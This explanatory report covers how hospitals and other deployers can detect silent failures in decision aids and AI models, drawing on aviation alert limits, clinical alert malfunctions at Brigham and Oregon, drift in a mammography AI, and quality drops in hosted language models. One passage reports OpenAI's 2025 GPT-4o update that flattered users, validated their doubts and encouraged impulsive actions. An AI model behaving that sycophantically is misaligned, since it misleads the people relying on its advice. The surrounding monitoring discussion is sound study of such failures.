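A system that alerted constantly would meet the integrity requirement, so the rules also limit interruptions. On an APV-I approach, the probability of an interruption in any 15 seconds must not exceed 8 × 10⁻⁶. A hospital needs a similar limit because false alarms also do harm.

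### What carries over to a learned model

A hospital can use the same structure to state how bad the sepsis program may get, how soon staff must hear of it and how often the warning may fail. It can also derive a requirement for the model from a requirement for the whole system, although Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that the link between the two is often unclear. Pai's example is an aircraft system that uses a camera and a neural network to warn pilots about "No Entry" signs as they taxi. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, the chance of seven or more misses in 12 is about 0.5 in 10,000, well within the limit. The chance reaches the limit when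 the network misses the sign in 12.4% of images. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 10% per image, which engineers can test.

That calculation assumes that a miss in one image doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. Pai defends the assumption, but if glare that hid the sign in one image always hid it in all 12, the system would miss 10% of signs, 500 times the objective.

The protection level is harder to transfer, because it needs a trusted model of the error. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate one for a landing aid in which a neural network finds known points on a runway in a camera image. Four corners give eight image coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so two measurements are left over as a check. If the network misplaces one corner, the four usually no longer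 fit the runway's shape. But some combinations of errors still fit it perfectly and move the estimated position. The protection level is therefore infinite unless the engineers assume something about which faults can occur. Bruvik and colleagues get a finite one by assuming a particular distribution of ordinary errors and a fixed list of possible faults. They also need the network's stated uncertainties to be accurate, a condition that *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) calls crucial.

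A sepsis score has no physical requirement, like the dimensions of a runway, from which to set an alert limit. If the new analyser makes every score slightly low, comparing the scores with one another won't reveal the error, and nobody has a list of all the ways in which next year's patients might differ from last year's. The hospital has to wait for diagnoses to check the scores. Because one missed patient doesn't prove a decline, its alert limit has to apply to a rate or a running total, not to a single score as aviation's applies to a single position.

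### From tolerable harm to a number of days

Suppose the program makes 400 decisions a day and 5% of the patients have sepsis, so there are 20 true cases. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 0.90, so it catches 18 and misses two. If sensitivity falls to 0.80, it misses four, which is two more a day on average. If the hospital will tolerate at most 10 extra misses from any one decline, it has five days to notice the decline and respond.

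In general, let *N* be the number of decisions a day, *p* the share that are true cases, *s*₀ and *s*₁ the sensitivity before and after the decline, and *H* the number of extra misses the hospital will tolerate. The longest acceptable delay in days is

*D* = *H* / [*N* × *p* × (*s*₀ − *s*₁)]

which in the example is 10 / (400 × 0.05 × 0.10) = 5. Changing one input at a time gives quite different deadlines:

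| Change to the example | Extra misses a day | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 days |
| 2,000 decisions a day | 10 | 1 day |
| True cases are 1% of patients | 0.4 | 25 days |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.60 | 6 | 1.7 days |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.88 | 0.4 | 25 days |
| Tolerance of 2 extra misses | 2 | 1 day |

A larger hospital has less time but collects evidence faster. A hospital sees 100 true cases before the tolerance runs out, whether it makes 400 or 2,000 decisions a day, because *N* × *p* × *D* equals *H* / (*s*₀ − *s*₁). Late diagnoses put the larger hospital at a disadvantage. If doctors confirm sepsis two days after admission, the smaller hospital loses two of its five days, while the larger one reaches its deadline before the first diagnosis arrives. The larger hospital would need an earlier sign of trouble, such as a sudden drop in the number of pages.

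The formula also covers the time people take to respond to a warning, because patients go on being missed until someone acts. If the wards need a day to set up manual screening, the warning has to arrive within four days. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends reporting the harm that occurs before the alert and the last moment at which someone could still have intervened safely. Aviation also divides its time budget. According to Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, systems like EGNOS get only part of the total time to alert. A hospital can give the laboratory, the analyst and the ward separate deadlines that add up to the total.

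Nurses may, on their own, spot some of the patients the program misses. If they spot half, the harm builds up half as fast and the hospital has ten days. The hospital should measure that share before relying on it, because nurses who trust the program may look less carefully.

### Sudden and gradual declines

The five-day answer assumes that sensitivity drops overnight, as it might after a software update. Suppose instead that it falls by 0.001 a day as the patients slowly change. The extra misses then grow with the square of the time:

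extra misses after *D* days = *N* × *p* × 0.001 × *D*² / 2 = 0.01 × *D*²

The hospital reaches its tolerance of 10 extra missed patients after about 32 days, when sensitivity is still 0.87. A monitor that warns only when sensitivity falls to 0.80 would not do so until day 100, when the program would already have missed 100 extra patients. A fixed floor is therefore a reasonable limit for sudden failures but a bad one for slow decline, which needs a limit on the running total of extra missed patients. However, a fall of three percentage points is much harder to measure than a fall of ten.

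### Limits for the whole hospital or for each group

A good average can hide a serious failure in one group. Suppose four of the 20 daily cases are cancer patients, and the program's sensitivity for them falls from 0.90 to 0.50 while it stays at 0.90 for everyone else. The program catches 2 + 14.4 = 16.4 cases a day, so its overall sensitivity is 0.82. A hospital-wide floor of 0.80 would not trigger a warning, even though the program misses half of the cancer patients with sepsis.

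In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of 94 studies, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) note that such local failures are common and that overall measures don't reveal them. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reports that a sepsis model used in more than half of US hospitals performed worse at centres with more cancer patients, more sepsis cases and more patients with several conditions. Because this compares hospitals, it doesn't prove that the model did worse on the cancer patients themselves, but it gives a hospital good reason to check.

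Separate limits for every ward, age band and diagnosis would leave too few cases in each group and produce many false alarms. A hospital would do better to choose a few groups in advance, based on where the FMEA predicts trouble and where a miss would do most harm.

### Who sets the tolerance

Choosing *H* means deciding how many extra patients a program may miss before someone must step in. A hospital that doesn't state this number still sets one by how often it checks sensitivity. If it checks once a year and a decline starts the day after a check, two extra misses a day add up to about 730 before the next check.

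In both older fields, someone other than the maker makes this decision. EUSPA leaves the requirements to the authority responsible for each kind of transport, and in 2023 only aviation had set any. DoD expects contractors to reduce severe failures to a level the buyer accepts, or to offer the buyer alternatives. For a decision aid, the natural choice is the deployer's clinical leadership, preferably with patients involved, since they suffer the consequences of missed failures. Engineers who build the monitor should advise on what it can detect, but if they also set the tolerance, they are likely to choose one their monitor already meets. The maker has to contribute too. Mercolli and colleagues argue that a clinic without access to the maker's risk assessment must assume the worst about the software.

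*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks designers to state, for each condition they monitor, the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the matter. For the sepsis program, the core of such a requirement could read:

In at least 95% of simulated declines, wards will start manual screening before the decline has caused ten extra missed cases, or four among cancer patients. The simulations will include sudden falls in sensitivity to 0.80 and 0.60 and a gradual fall of 0.001 a day. The medical director sets these limits and decides when normal use may resume.

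Engineers can test this by lowering the scores in old records from a chosen date and counting the extra misses until the wards respond. The program may well fail this test, because 20 true cases a day is a small sample. The hospital would then have to keep manual screening alongside the program, find a faster signal, or openly accept more misses.

### When the requirement names the wrong measure

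A requirement is useless, even if it is precise and testable, when it specifies a measure that users' decisions don't depend on. AUROC, a common choice, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. Suppose the hospital requires an AUROC of at least 0.85, and the new analyser then lowers every score by 0.08. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. But some septic patients' scores now fall below the alert threshold, so the nurse isn't paged about them.

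Scores that arrive too late to help can also improve the same measure, as when a sepsis score rises after a doctor has already begun to suspect sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of a sepsis model on 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when predictions from every stage of the hospital stay were counted, but the researchers found a mismatch between when information reached the model and when clinicians most needed the model's help.

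Average error has a similar weakness. *Loud or Silent?* (Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) studies models that estimate the percentage of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. A value of 40% or less leads to a referral for heart failure. A model that estimates 48% when the true value is 60% is wrong by 12 points, but the patient rightly gets no referral, whereas one that estimates 41% when the true value is 39% is wrong by only two points, but a patient with heart failure misses a referral. Bui and colleagues therefore count errors that change the referral separately from those that don't.

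Some teams set limits on changes in the input data instead, because they can measure those without waiting for outcomes. But Leest, Raibulet and colleagues point out that many such changes are harmless and that some failures produce no detectable change in the data. An input alarm can be a useful early sign, but it can't replace a limit on missed cases.

Engineers can check a proposed measure before anyone writes it into a contract. They can subtract 0.08 from every score in last year's records, recompute the measure, and count how many septic patients lose their alert. If patients lose alerts but the measure stays the same, the hospital needs a different measure.

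## Checking settings, codes and versions

A sepsis model can stop helping, even though the model itself hasn't changed, because someone has changed a drug code, a setting or the software around it. These failures are among the easiest to look for because staff don't have to wait for diagnoses. They can compare the system with a record of how it should be set up, or test it on a case whose correct answer they already know. The most detailed account of these failures comes from a Boston hospital whose alerts follow fixed rules, but a learned model gets its data through the same kinds of codes and settings.

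### The thyroid alert that faded

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often makes the thyroid underactive. Brigham and Women's Hospital therefore wanted every patient on the drug to have a yearly thyroid test. Its electronic record showed doctors a reminder if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year.

In November 2009 someone changed the record's internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder, which still searched for 40. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) explains why the effect was hard to see. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. Patients who started later had the new code, but they would not have qualified for a reminder in their first year, so the fault made no difference for 12 months. Reminders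 then gradually became less frequent as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013. He was demonstrating the record system for a study comparing several such products and chose the thyroid reminder as his example. It failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The fault had gone undetected for about 39 months, and the hospital fixed the rule the day after he found it.

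The team estimated the loss by fitting a trend line to the daily number of reminders before and after the fault, allowing for quiet weekends. The line predicted 33,293 reminders during the fault, but the system produced 23,519, so about 9,774 were missing. Because the alert still fired about 71% as often as it should have, a doctor who saw it regularly had little reason to think it was broken. Probably far fewer than 9,774 patients were affected, because one patient can trigger the same reminder many times.

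### The lead alert that stopped

The team then graphed the firing history of all 201 active alerts and saw an unusual pattern in one, a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, which Massachusetts law requires doctors to check for regularly. The reminder had abruptly begun firing less often in 2009, then stopped, and started again in 2011. The matching reminders for children aged one, three and four had kept firing as normal.

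Finding the cause was harder. The hospital required staff to record every rule change by hand in a separate database, which showed no change to this rule since 2006. A little-known automatic log showed several edits at about the right times, but a software fault made it impossible to put them in order. The investigators had to go back to old backup tapes, which showed that somebody had added two conditions to the rule, one on the patient's sex and one on smoking status, without specifying which values should count. The system treated the empty conditions as false, so no child could meet them. Somebody later removed them, again without leaving a note.

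Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer opened the wrong rule. Testing would not have revealed the error, because engineers at the time tested only the rule they had meant to change. The fault lasted 850 days and suppressed an estimated 176,708 reminders, about 208 a day.

### Surges that users reported at once

Two other faults at the Brigham produced too many alerts, and users complained almost immediately. One followed a software upgrade that the hospital had considered low-risk, in which programmers tidied up the code that handles reminders. Reminders then began to appear for the wrong patients, often several times. A healthy two-month-old boy's record showed reminders for mammograms, Pap smears and a cholesterol test. Across the system, alerts fired 1,240,017 times, compared with the 380,835 expected from the trend. The hospital fixed the problem within a few days.

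The other surge involved a reminder to prescribe aspirin or a similar antiplatelet drug to patients with coronary artery disease. The reminder relied on an outside service to identify antiplatelet drugs. After a server restart, the service identified none, so doctors saw the reminder even for patients already on aspirin. It fired 94,343 times in 19 days, compared with an expected 24,751. Although users reported the fault quickly, the technical teams needed most of that time to trace it.

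Users can also explain what is wrong with a false alert. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that told doctors to monitor drug levels in patients on cyclosporine, which is necessary for the oral form but not for eye drops. Doctors who dismissed it typed comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" Such comments could not have exposed another failure in the paper, in which a reminder silently stopped appearing for some patients. The reminder, to offer smokers treatment, stayed off if the patient was already taking varenicline, a drug that helps people quit. When a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes came on the market, it was automatically added to the drug list, and smokers who used it no longer triggered the reminder. One of the researchers found the problem after seeing an advert for the spray on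 Facebook.

To see whether other hospitals had similar problems, the Brigham team surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction and 19 had them at least once a year. Users' reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 sites, system testing at nine, and reviews of performance reports at six. Nobody was totally confident that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users.

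The survey is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The team sent it to a professional mailing list and does not claim that the replies are representative. People who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to answer. The figure for user reports also covers only faults that somebody found, so it is weak evidence of how well users detect silent ones. User reports were also the most common means of discovery in a later collection of 68 malfunctions, according to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*, but that collection too includes only faults that had been found.

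### What five checks would have caught

A hospital can run test patients through the live system, chart how often each alert fires, compare current settings with approved ones, keep automatic change logs, and show users which settings are active. None of these would have dealt with all four Brigham faults without careful design.

| Check | Thyroid alert | Lead alert | Upgrade surge | Antiplatelet surge |
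|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test patients** | Yes, with a new prescription backdated by a year | Yes, with a child of the right age | Yes, with a healthy baby who should get no adult reminders | Yes, with a heart patient on aspirin, tested daily |
| **Firing-rate chart** | Only after the first year | Yes, within a week or so | Yes, but users were as quick | Yes, but users were as quick |
| **Settings comparison** | Only if it included drug codes | Yes, the next day | No, since nobody had edited the rules | Only if it included drug classes |
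| **Change log** | Only if it linked codes to rules | Cause and date, once someone looked | Staff already knew about the upgrade | No, since nobody had edited anything |
| **Settings shown to users** | No | No, since the alert was on | No | No |

### Test patients in the live system

A test patient is an invented record with a known correct result. The hospital enters one test patient who should trigger the alert and one who should not, then checks both after every change. It also needs to check them daily, because the antiplatelet fault began with a server restart, not an edit.

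Whether a test catches a fault depends on the details of the test patient's record. A test patient created in 2008 would have carried the old amiodarone code and kept triggering the reminder, so the test would have passed throughout the fault. To find the fault, someone had to enter a new prescription, as a doctor would, and date it more than a year back. The lead reminder covers children aged 23 to 29 months, so a test patient would become too old for it within about six months unless a program kept moving the birth date forward.

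Many hospitals run such tests only in a separate copy of the record system. Wright, Aaron and Sittig (2017), in *Testing electronic health records in the "production" environment*, warn that the copy often differs from the system clinicians use. A drug code might be correct in one and out of date in the other. But live testing isn't always allowed. *A Standards‐Based, Cloud‐Hosted CDS System for Gonorrhea Treatment and HIV Screening* describes an alert project where policy forbade the team from creating artificial cases in the live record.

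Such a hospital can use real patients instead. A weekly query could list everyone who has taken amiodarone for more than a year without a thyroid test, then count how many triggered the reminder. The query should find the drug by its name or ingredient, because a search for code 40 would miss the same patients as the alert and wrongly show no problem.

### Charts of how often each alert fires

A control chart plots a count over time, with an average line and a limit on either side. Random counts have a standard deviation of roughly the square root of their average, so with an average of *c* the usual limits are

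*c* ± 3√*c*

If the lead reminder normally fired 208 times a day, or 1,456 times a week, the weekly limits would be about 1,342 and 1,570. A week without any reminders would be unmistakable. The thyroid reminder should have fired about 196 times a week, which gives limits of 154 and 238. About a fifth of those reminders would have to disappear before a typical week fell below the lower limit. A rule that also flags eight weeks in a row below the average could catch a smaller fall. However, if the software recalculated the average from recent weeks, the average would fall as the reminders did, and the chart might never flag the decline.

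Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of data on 226 alert rules at Oregon Health & Science University. One expert inspected graphs of the data by eye and picked out 21 suspicious rules. After investigation, four were confirmed as malfunctions, eight were expected changes and nine remained unexplained.

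Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four:

- A reminder to give the flu vaccine before discharge was missing for two winters. An analyst had to switch it back on each season and was on leave both times.
- An alert for missing height measurements in a cancer clinic, where doctors use height to calculate chemotherapy doses, stopped when the clinic's entry in the scheduling system became inactive.
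- An alert about the blood thinner enoxaparin fell from at least 60 firings a month to fewer than 10 after the pharmacy updated its drug list.
- An alert about heart drugs at least doubled after someone edited it, although the edit should have made it rarer. Nobody could explain why.

The heart-drug alert shows that users don't always report extra alerts. It had been firing about 200 times a month before the rate doubled, and the extra alerts, spread across a whole hospital, were much less obvious than a mammogram reminder for a baby.

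The researchers then tested whether control charts would flag the same rules as the expert. The charts suited only 154 of the rules, because the others had no stable period to serve as a baseline. They flagged 18 of the 19 suspicious rules to which the researchers could apply them, but also 44 that the expert had considered normal, so only 29% of the flagged rules matched the expert's list. These figures measure agreement with one expert's judgment. Nobody investigated the 44, and some may have been broken. The charts caught three of the four confirmed malfunctions. They missed the one in the flu reminder, which only someone who expected that reminder to fire more often every winter would have noticed.

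The charts flagged 62 rules over five years, or about one new rule a month, which is few enough for a hospital to look into despite the 29% match. Live charts might behave differently because they can't use later data to calculate the average. The charts would also find few malfunctions. Four in 8,300 months of alert activity would mean about one a year at a hospital with 200 alerts, or nearly four if all nine unexplained cases were also malfunctions. Kindler and Martinson (2024), in *Detecting atypical alert behavior through statistical process control*, propose a dashboard of such charts so that staff can review odd alerts early. The Oregon team thought its unexplained cases would have been easier to solve in near real time.

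Charts can also draw attention to an alert that works as written but no longer suits the hospital. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic. The team ranked the alerts by how often staff overrode them and showed the trends to a panel of more than 30 specialists. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of these had been steady over the six months studied, and three had risen sharply.

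The team investigated one of the three alerts, a warning that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Technical staff found no logic error or software change. The rise came at about the time the clinic ended universal masking for COVID-19, and nurses at the hospital with most of the overrides felt the warning concerned infection-control staff rather than them. The team recommended sending it only to infection-control staff. A team using this method can review a great many alerts in one meeting, but the method starts from alerts that fired and were unwelcome, so the Brigham's lead reminder would have dropped off the list on the day it stopped firing.

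### Comparing current settings with approved ones

Each night, a program can copy every live rule, threshold and version number, compare them with the last approved copy, and report any difference to a named person. The next morning, this check would have shown the two extra conditions in the lead rule. It would also catch an update that reset a sepsis model's alert threshold.

The thyroid rule would have passed the comparison every night for 39 months, because it still matched the version the hospital had approved. The comparison therefore has to include whatever a rule depends on. It should check whether doctors' new orders still use each code in the rule, whether each clinic still exists in the scheduling system, and whether each drug class still contains any drugs. Those three checks would have exposed the thyroid fault, the cancer-clinic fault in Oregon and the Brigham's antiplatelet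 surge. The flu reminder needs an approved calendar, because it should be off for only half the year.

A comparison that is too broad produces a long list of harmless differences. Drug databases often gain entries every day or week, and few of the new entries matter. For cases like the varenicline spray, Wright and colleagues suggest notifying staff when an existing drug appears in a new form, such as a spray or eye drops, so that someone can decide whether the alerts that mention the drug still make sense.

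### Change logs

A log of edits can greatly shorten the search for why an alert stopped, but it does not notify anyone of the failure. In Oregon, the date of an edit to the heart-drug rule matched the exact day the rule began firing more often. For many other rules, each new edit overwrote the record of the last, which made old anomalies harder to explain.

The software should log each change automatically, recording who made it, when, and the old and new values. At the Brigham, people forgot or skipped the handwritten log, and the automatic one was broken. Someone should therefore test the log by making a harmless edit and checking that it appears correctly. For the thyroid fault, an entry showing the code change from 40 to 7099 would have been useful, but only if the people who maintained the alerts had seen it and known which rules used the old code.

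### Showing users the active settings

The officers on Muros reportedly lacked the password for the look-ahead settings, but a permanent notice could have shown them that the look-ahead zone was off. The status of hospital alerts is harder to display because a doctor can't check 200 rules for every patient. Both of the Brigham's silent alerts were also switched on, so an accurate "active" label would have made matters worse by implying that they worked.

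The date an alert last fired is more informative. If the lead reminder had shown "last shown 14 months ago", a pediatrician might well have questioned it. The thyroid reminder would still have seemed to be working, because it kept firing for some patients.

### When a provider changes a hosted model

Many organisations now use language models that run on a provider's computers, and the provider can alter or break the service without the organisation changing anything. Providers' reports describe several such cases, apart from deliberate switches to a substitute model when the usual one is unavailable. The reports cover only incidents that a provider noticed and chose to publish, so they can't show how often quality drops.

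OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that the company began releasing on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

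Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the user data was positive. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. This failure is more awkward than a broken hospital alert because some users may prefer the worse version. A person asking for advice on a risky decision may give a higher rating to an adviser who agrees with them. OpenAI thinks that training on users' thumbs-up ratings probably contributed to the problem.

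In August and September 2025, faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made the models' output worse. According to *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, one fault affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic posted the notice on 9 September, 35 days after the first fault began and four days after the second ended. In it, the company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped to isolate the faults.

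Anthropic later identified three faults. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists them as requests sent to the wrong servers, answers with odd characters or broken code, and lower-quality responses being selected too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the faults affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour and at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems.

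In spring 2026 the company traced a new round of complaints to three changes in products built on its models, including Claude Code, a programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

- From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code used medium reasoning effort by default instead of high, to reduce long waits. A message in the product explained the change.
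- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software should have cleared the model's earlier reasoning once, but it did so at every turn, so the model became forgetful and repetitive.
- From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between steps to 25. A broader evaluation later found a 3% drop in performance.

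The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like signs of a general decline. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Weeks of testing had shown no harm from the word limit, because the tests did not include the evaluation that later revealed the drop. Anthropic says it was able to find the problems because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. It has since promised to have more staff use the public version, run a broad set of tests on every change to the instructions, and release risky changes gradually.

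### Checking a model that someone else runs

A deployer can send a fixed set of questions with known answers to a hosted model every day, much as a hospital uses test patients. The questions have to take the same route as real users' work. Anthropic's changes in 2026 did not affect its API, the direct connection that programmers use, so a test sent through the API would have passed while people using Claude Code got worse answers. A test of short, new conversations would also have missed the bug that appeared only after an hour of inactivity.

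The number of test questions needed depends on how often the fault appears. If a fault puts stray characters into 1% of answers at random, a run of 50 questions has a 39% chance of producing at least one affected answer (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and a run of 300 has a 95% chance. At a rate of 16%, 20 questions would nearly always be enough. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, says the company added a test for unexpected characters before each release.

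A general decline takes far more questions to detect. Suppose the share of correct answers falls from 80% to 77%. With 500 different questions in each of two runs, the difference has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so a three-point drop could easily be chance. Each run would need about 1,500 questions for the drop to be twice the standard error. Asking the same questions each time reduces the noise, but the deployer then has to watch for a model that has learned those particular answers.

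Charts of simple quantities may give an earlier sign. Lower reasoning effort should shorten response times, and the word limit should shorten answers. Anthropic believes that the idle-session bug made users reach their usage limits sooner, which a chart of daily usage might have shown. Users can't prove that quality has fallen from these measurements alone, and a wordier model arrived on 16 April, the same day as the word limit, so their effects on answer length could have partly cancelled out. But the measurements are very easy to collect and don't require anyone to judge an answer.

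Comparing settings helps less, because the deployer can see and record only those on its own side, such as the model's name, the instructions it sends and the effort level. The model may change while its name stays the same. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year. If the provider offers dated versions, a deployer can stay on one and test the next before moving. That protects against updates but not against faults like those of August 2025, which degraded answers without changing the model.

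A deployer should also keep its own log of requests and answers, with the time and the model's name. When Anthropic published the dates of the Sonnet 4 fault, an organisation with such a log could find the answers it received between 5 August and 4 September and recheck any that had influenced a decision. An organisation without a log would know only that some of the advice it received that month might have been bad.

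Showing people the active setting had a limited effect in Claude Code. After complaints about the lower default reasoning effort, Anthropic added notices at startup and a selector that made the current level easier to see and change. Most users stayed on medium effort, and the company eventually restored the higher default.

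## Measuring performance when outcomes come late or never

A hospital can confirm that every code, threshold and version is correct and still have a sepsis model that misses more patients than it did last year. The most direct way to detect this is to compare the model's output with outcome labels, but these often arrive too late. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait a blind period. It lasts days or weeks in card fraud, until customers report charges they didn't make, and years in some clinical predictions. Until the labels arrive, a hospital has to rely on earlier signals, such as an expert's opinion, the number of alerts, the model's confidence or its disagreement with other models.

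### Changed inputs and lost accuracy

If *X* is the data a model receives about a case and *Y* is the outcome, a distribution shift can change *P*(*X*), the mix of cases, or *P*(*Y* | *X*), the chance of the outcome among cases that look the same to the model, or both.

A change in the mix of patients may do no harm. If a hospital admits more young people with broken legs, the sepsis model's inputs change, but it may still score all of these patients correctly. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays that an Ontario hospital group took before and after COVID-19 arrived. A statistical test on the images and the X-ray model's outputs detected the change, with some delay, but the model's AUROC, averaged over the 14 conditions it looks for, stayed about the same. That average can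 hide a decline in one condition, and in a later test the AUROC for individual conditions did change more than the average.

Detecting a change in inputs can also take a lot of data. When the researchers gradually raised the share of male patients, their test found nothing with batches of 500 images but detected a 40% increase with batches of 4,000. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

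Accuracy can also fall while the inputs look stable. Fraudsters may learn to make purchases that resemble ordinary ones, so the same kind of transaction becomes riskier. In a test on about 590,000 card transactions, Solozobov's monitor detected every simulated change in the inputs but missed changes that affected only the link between inputs and fraud. No monitor that uses inputs alone could detect such a change, because the inputs look the same before and after it.

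The new blood analyser in the sepsis example changes both. Readings become slightly lower, and any given reading now comes from a slightly sicker patient. A check on the inputs might detect the lower average, but it would not show what caused it or how many patients had lost their alert. Leest and colleagues give the example of an online shop where visits by younger users suddenly drop. The cause might be an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, which is harmless; a rival's sale, which requires retraining the model; or a broken data feed, which needs repair.

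### Google's mammography AI in two London services

In English breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and a further review usually settles disagreements. The service recalls women with suspicious images for more tests. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Google's AI could replace the second reader.

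Researchers first ran the AI on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five services and counted every cancer that doctors found within 39 months. The AI flagged 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the first reader.

Between November 2023 and February 2024, the team ran the AI silently on new mammograms from 9,266 women at two London services, without affecting anyone's care. The team had used historical data to choose an operating threshold for each service. After about two weeks, they had no follow-up outcomes to check, so they looked at how many women the AI would have recalled. The AI would have recalled far more women than the first readers had, so the team raised the thresholds.

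| | AI, original threshold | First readers, same period | AI, new threshold | First readers, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Service 1** | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| **Service 2** | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The target was for the AI to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. The new threshold met it at service 1, but at service 2 the gap was still 5.3 points.

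The AI still ranked women as well as before. Its AUC (also called AUROC) was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms when the team used the same short follow-up for both. But too many healthy women now scored above the threshold. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* points out that a threshold set on historical images works only while new images resemble them.

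Kelly and colleagues blame the eight years between the data they used to set the thresholds and the live test. Scanners and the mix of cases had changed, and human readers had become more selective. In the older data, the AI already recalled 6.3% of women imaged on one Hologic model but 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one. The two machines imaged different women, so the scanner may not explain the whole gap.

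Recall rate was useful because recalls are more common than cancers. Among the 3,678 women in the first period, the AI would have recalled about 440 and the first readers about 175. At the study's average rate, only about 29 of these women would have had cancer, too few to show much about accuracy.

But a recall rate does not show whether the extra recalls find cancers, and it can stay level while a model misses more cancers and flags more healthy women. There is also no correct rate to aim for. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares six studies and finds that AI lowered recall in some programmes and raised it in others, apparently depending on the threshold and on how readers settled disagreements. A service therefore has to compare the AI's recall rate with that of its own readers and with its own past rates.

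The London problem was also relatively easy to notice, because it would have filled clinics with healthy women. If the newer scanners had lowered the scores instead, the AI would have recalled fewer women, and the service might have seen that as an improvement.

### How many cancers a check needs

To measure sensitivity directly, a service needs enough confirmed cancers. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus *d* around a sensitivity *s* is

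*n* = 1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) / *d*²

where *n* is the number of cancers, not the number of women screened. For an interval of plus or minus 5 points, *d* is 0.05. A sensitivity of 0.91 then requires 126 cancers, and a sensitivity of 0.54 requires 382.

Google's AI flagged 91% of the cancers found at the screening visit in a set of old mammograms, but only 54% when the count included cancers that appeared over the next 39 months. A service that scores the AI only against the first group gets an answer sooner but leaves out most of the cancers that everyone missed.

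Kelly and colleagues estimate that each group of women needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers for an interval of this width. By the formula, that number is right for a sensitivity between about 0.85 and 0.89. It is slightly more than a sensitivity of 0.91 requires, but only about half of what 0.54 requires. They equate it to 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, which seems too few, because their live test found 73 cancers in 9,266 women. At that rate, finding 150 to 200 cancers would take 19,000 to 25,000 examinations.

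For a service that screens 30,000 women a year, the numbers translate into months as follows:

| Cancers counted | Number needed | Months of screening | Further wait for outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the screening visit, sensitivity 0.91 | 126 | 6.4 | About 3 months |
| Found at the screening visit, authors' estimate | 150–200 | 7.6–10.2 | About 3 months |
| Found within 39 months, sensitivity 0.54 | 382 | 8.9 | 39 months |

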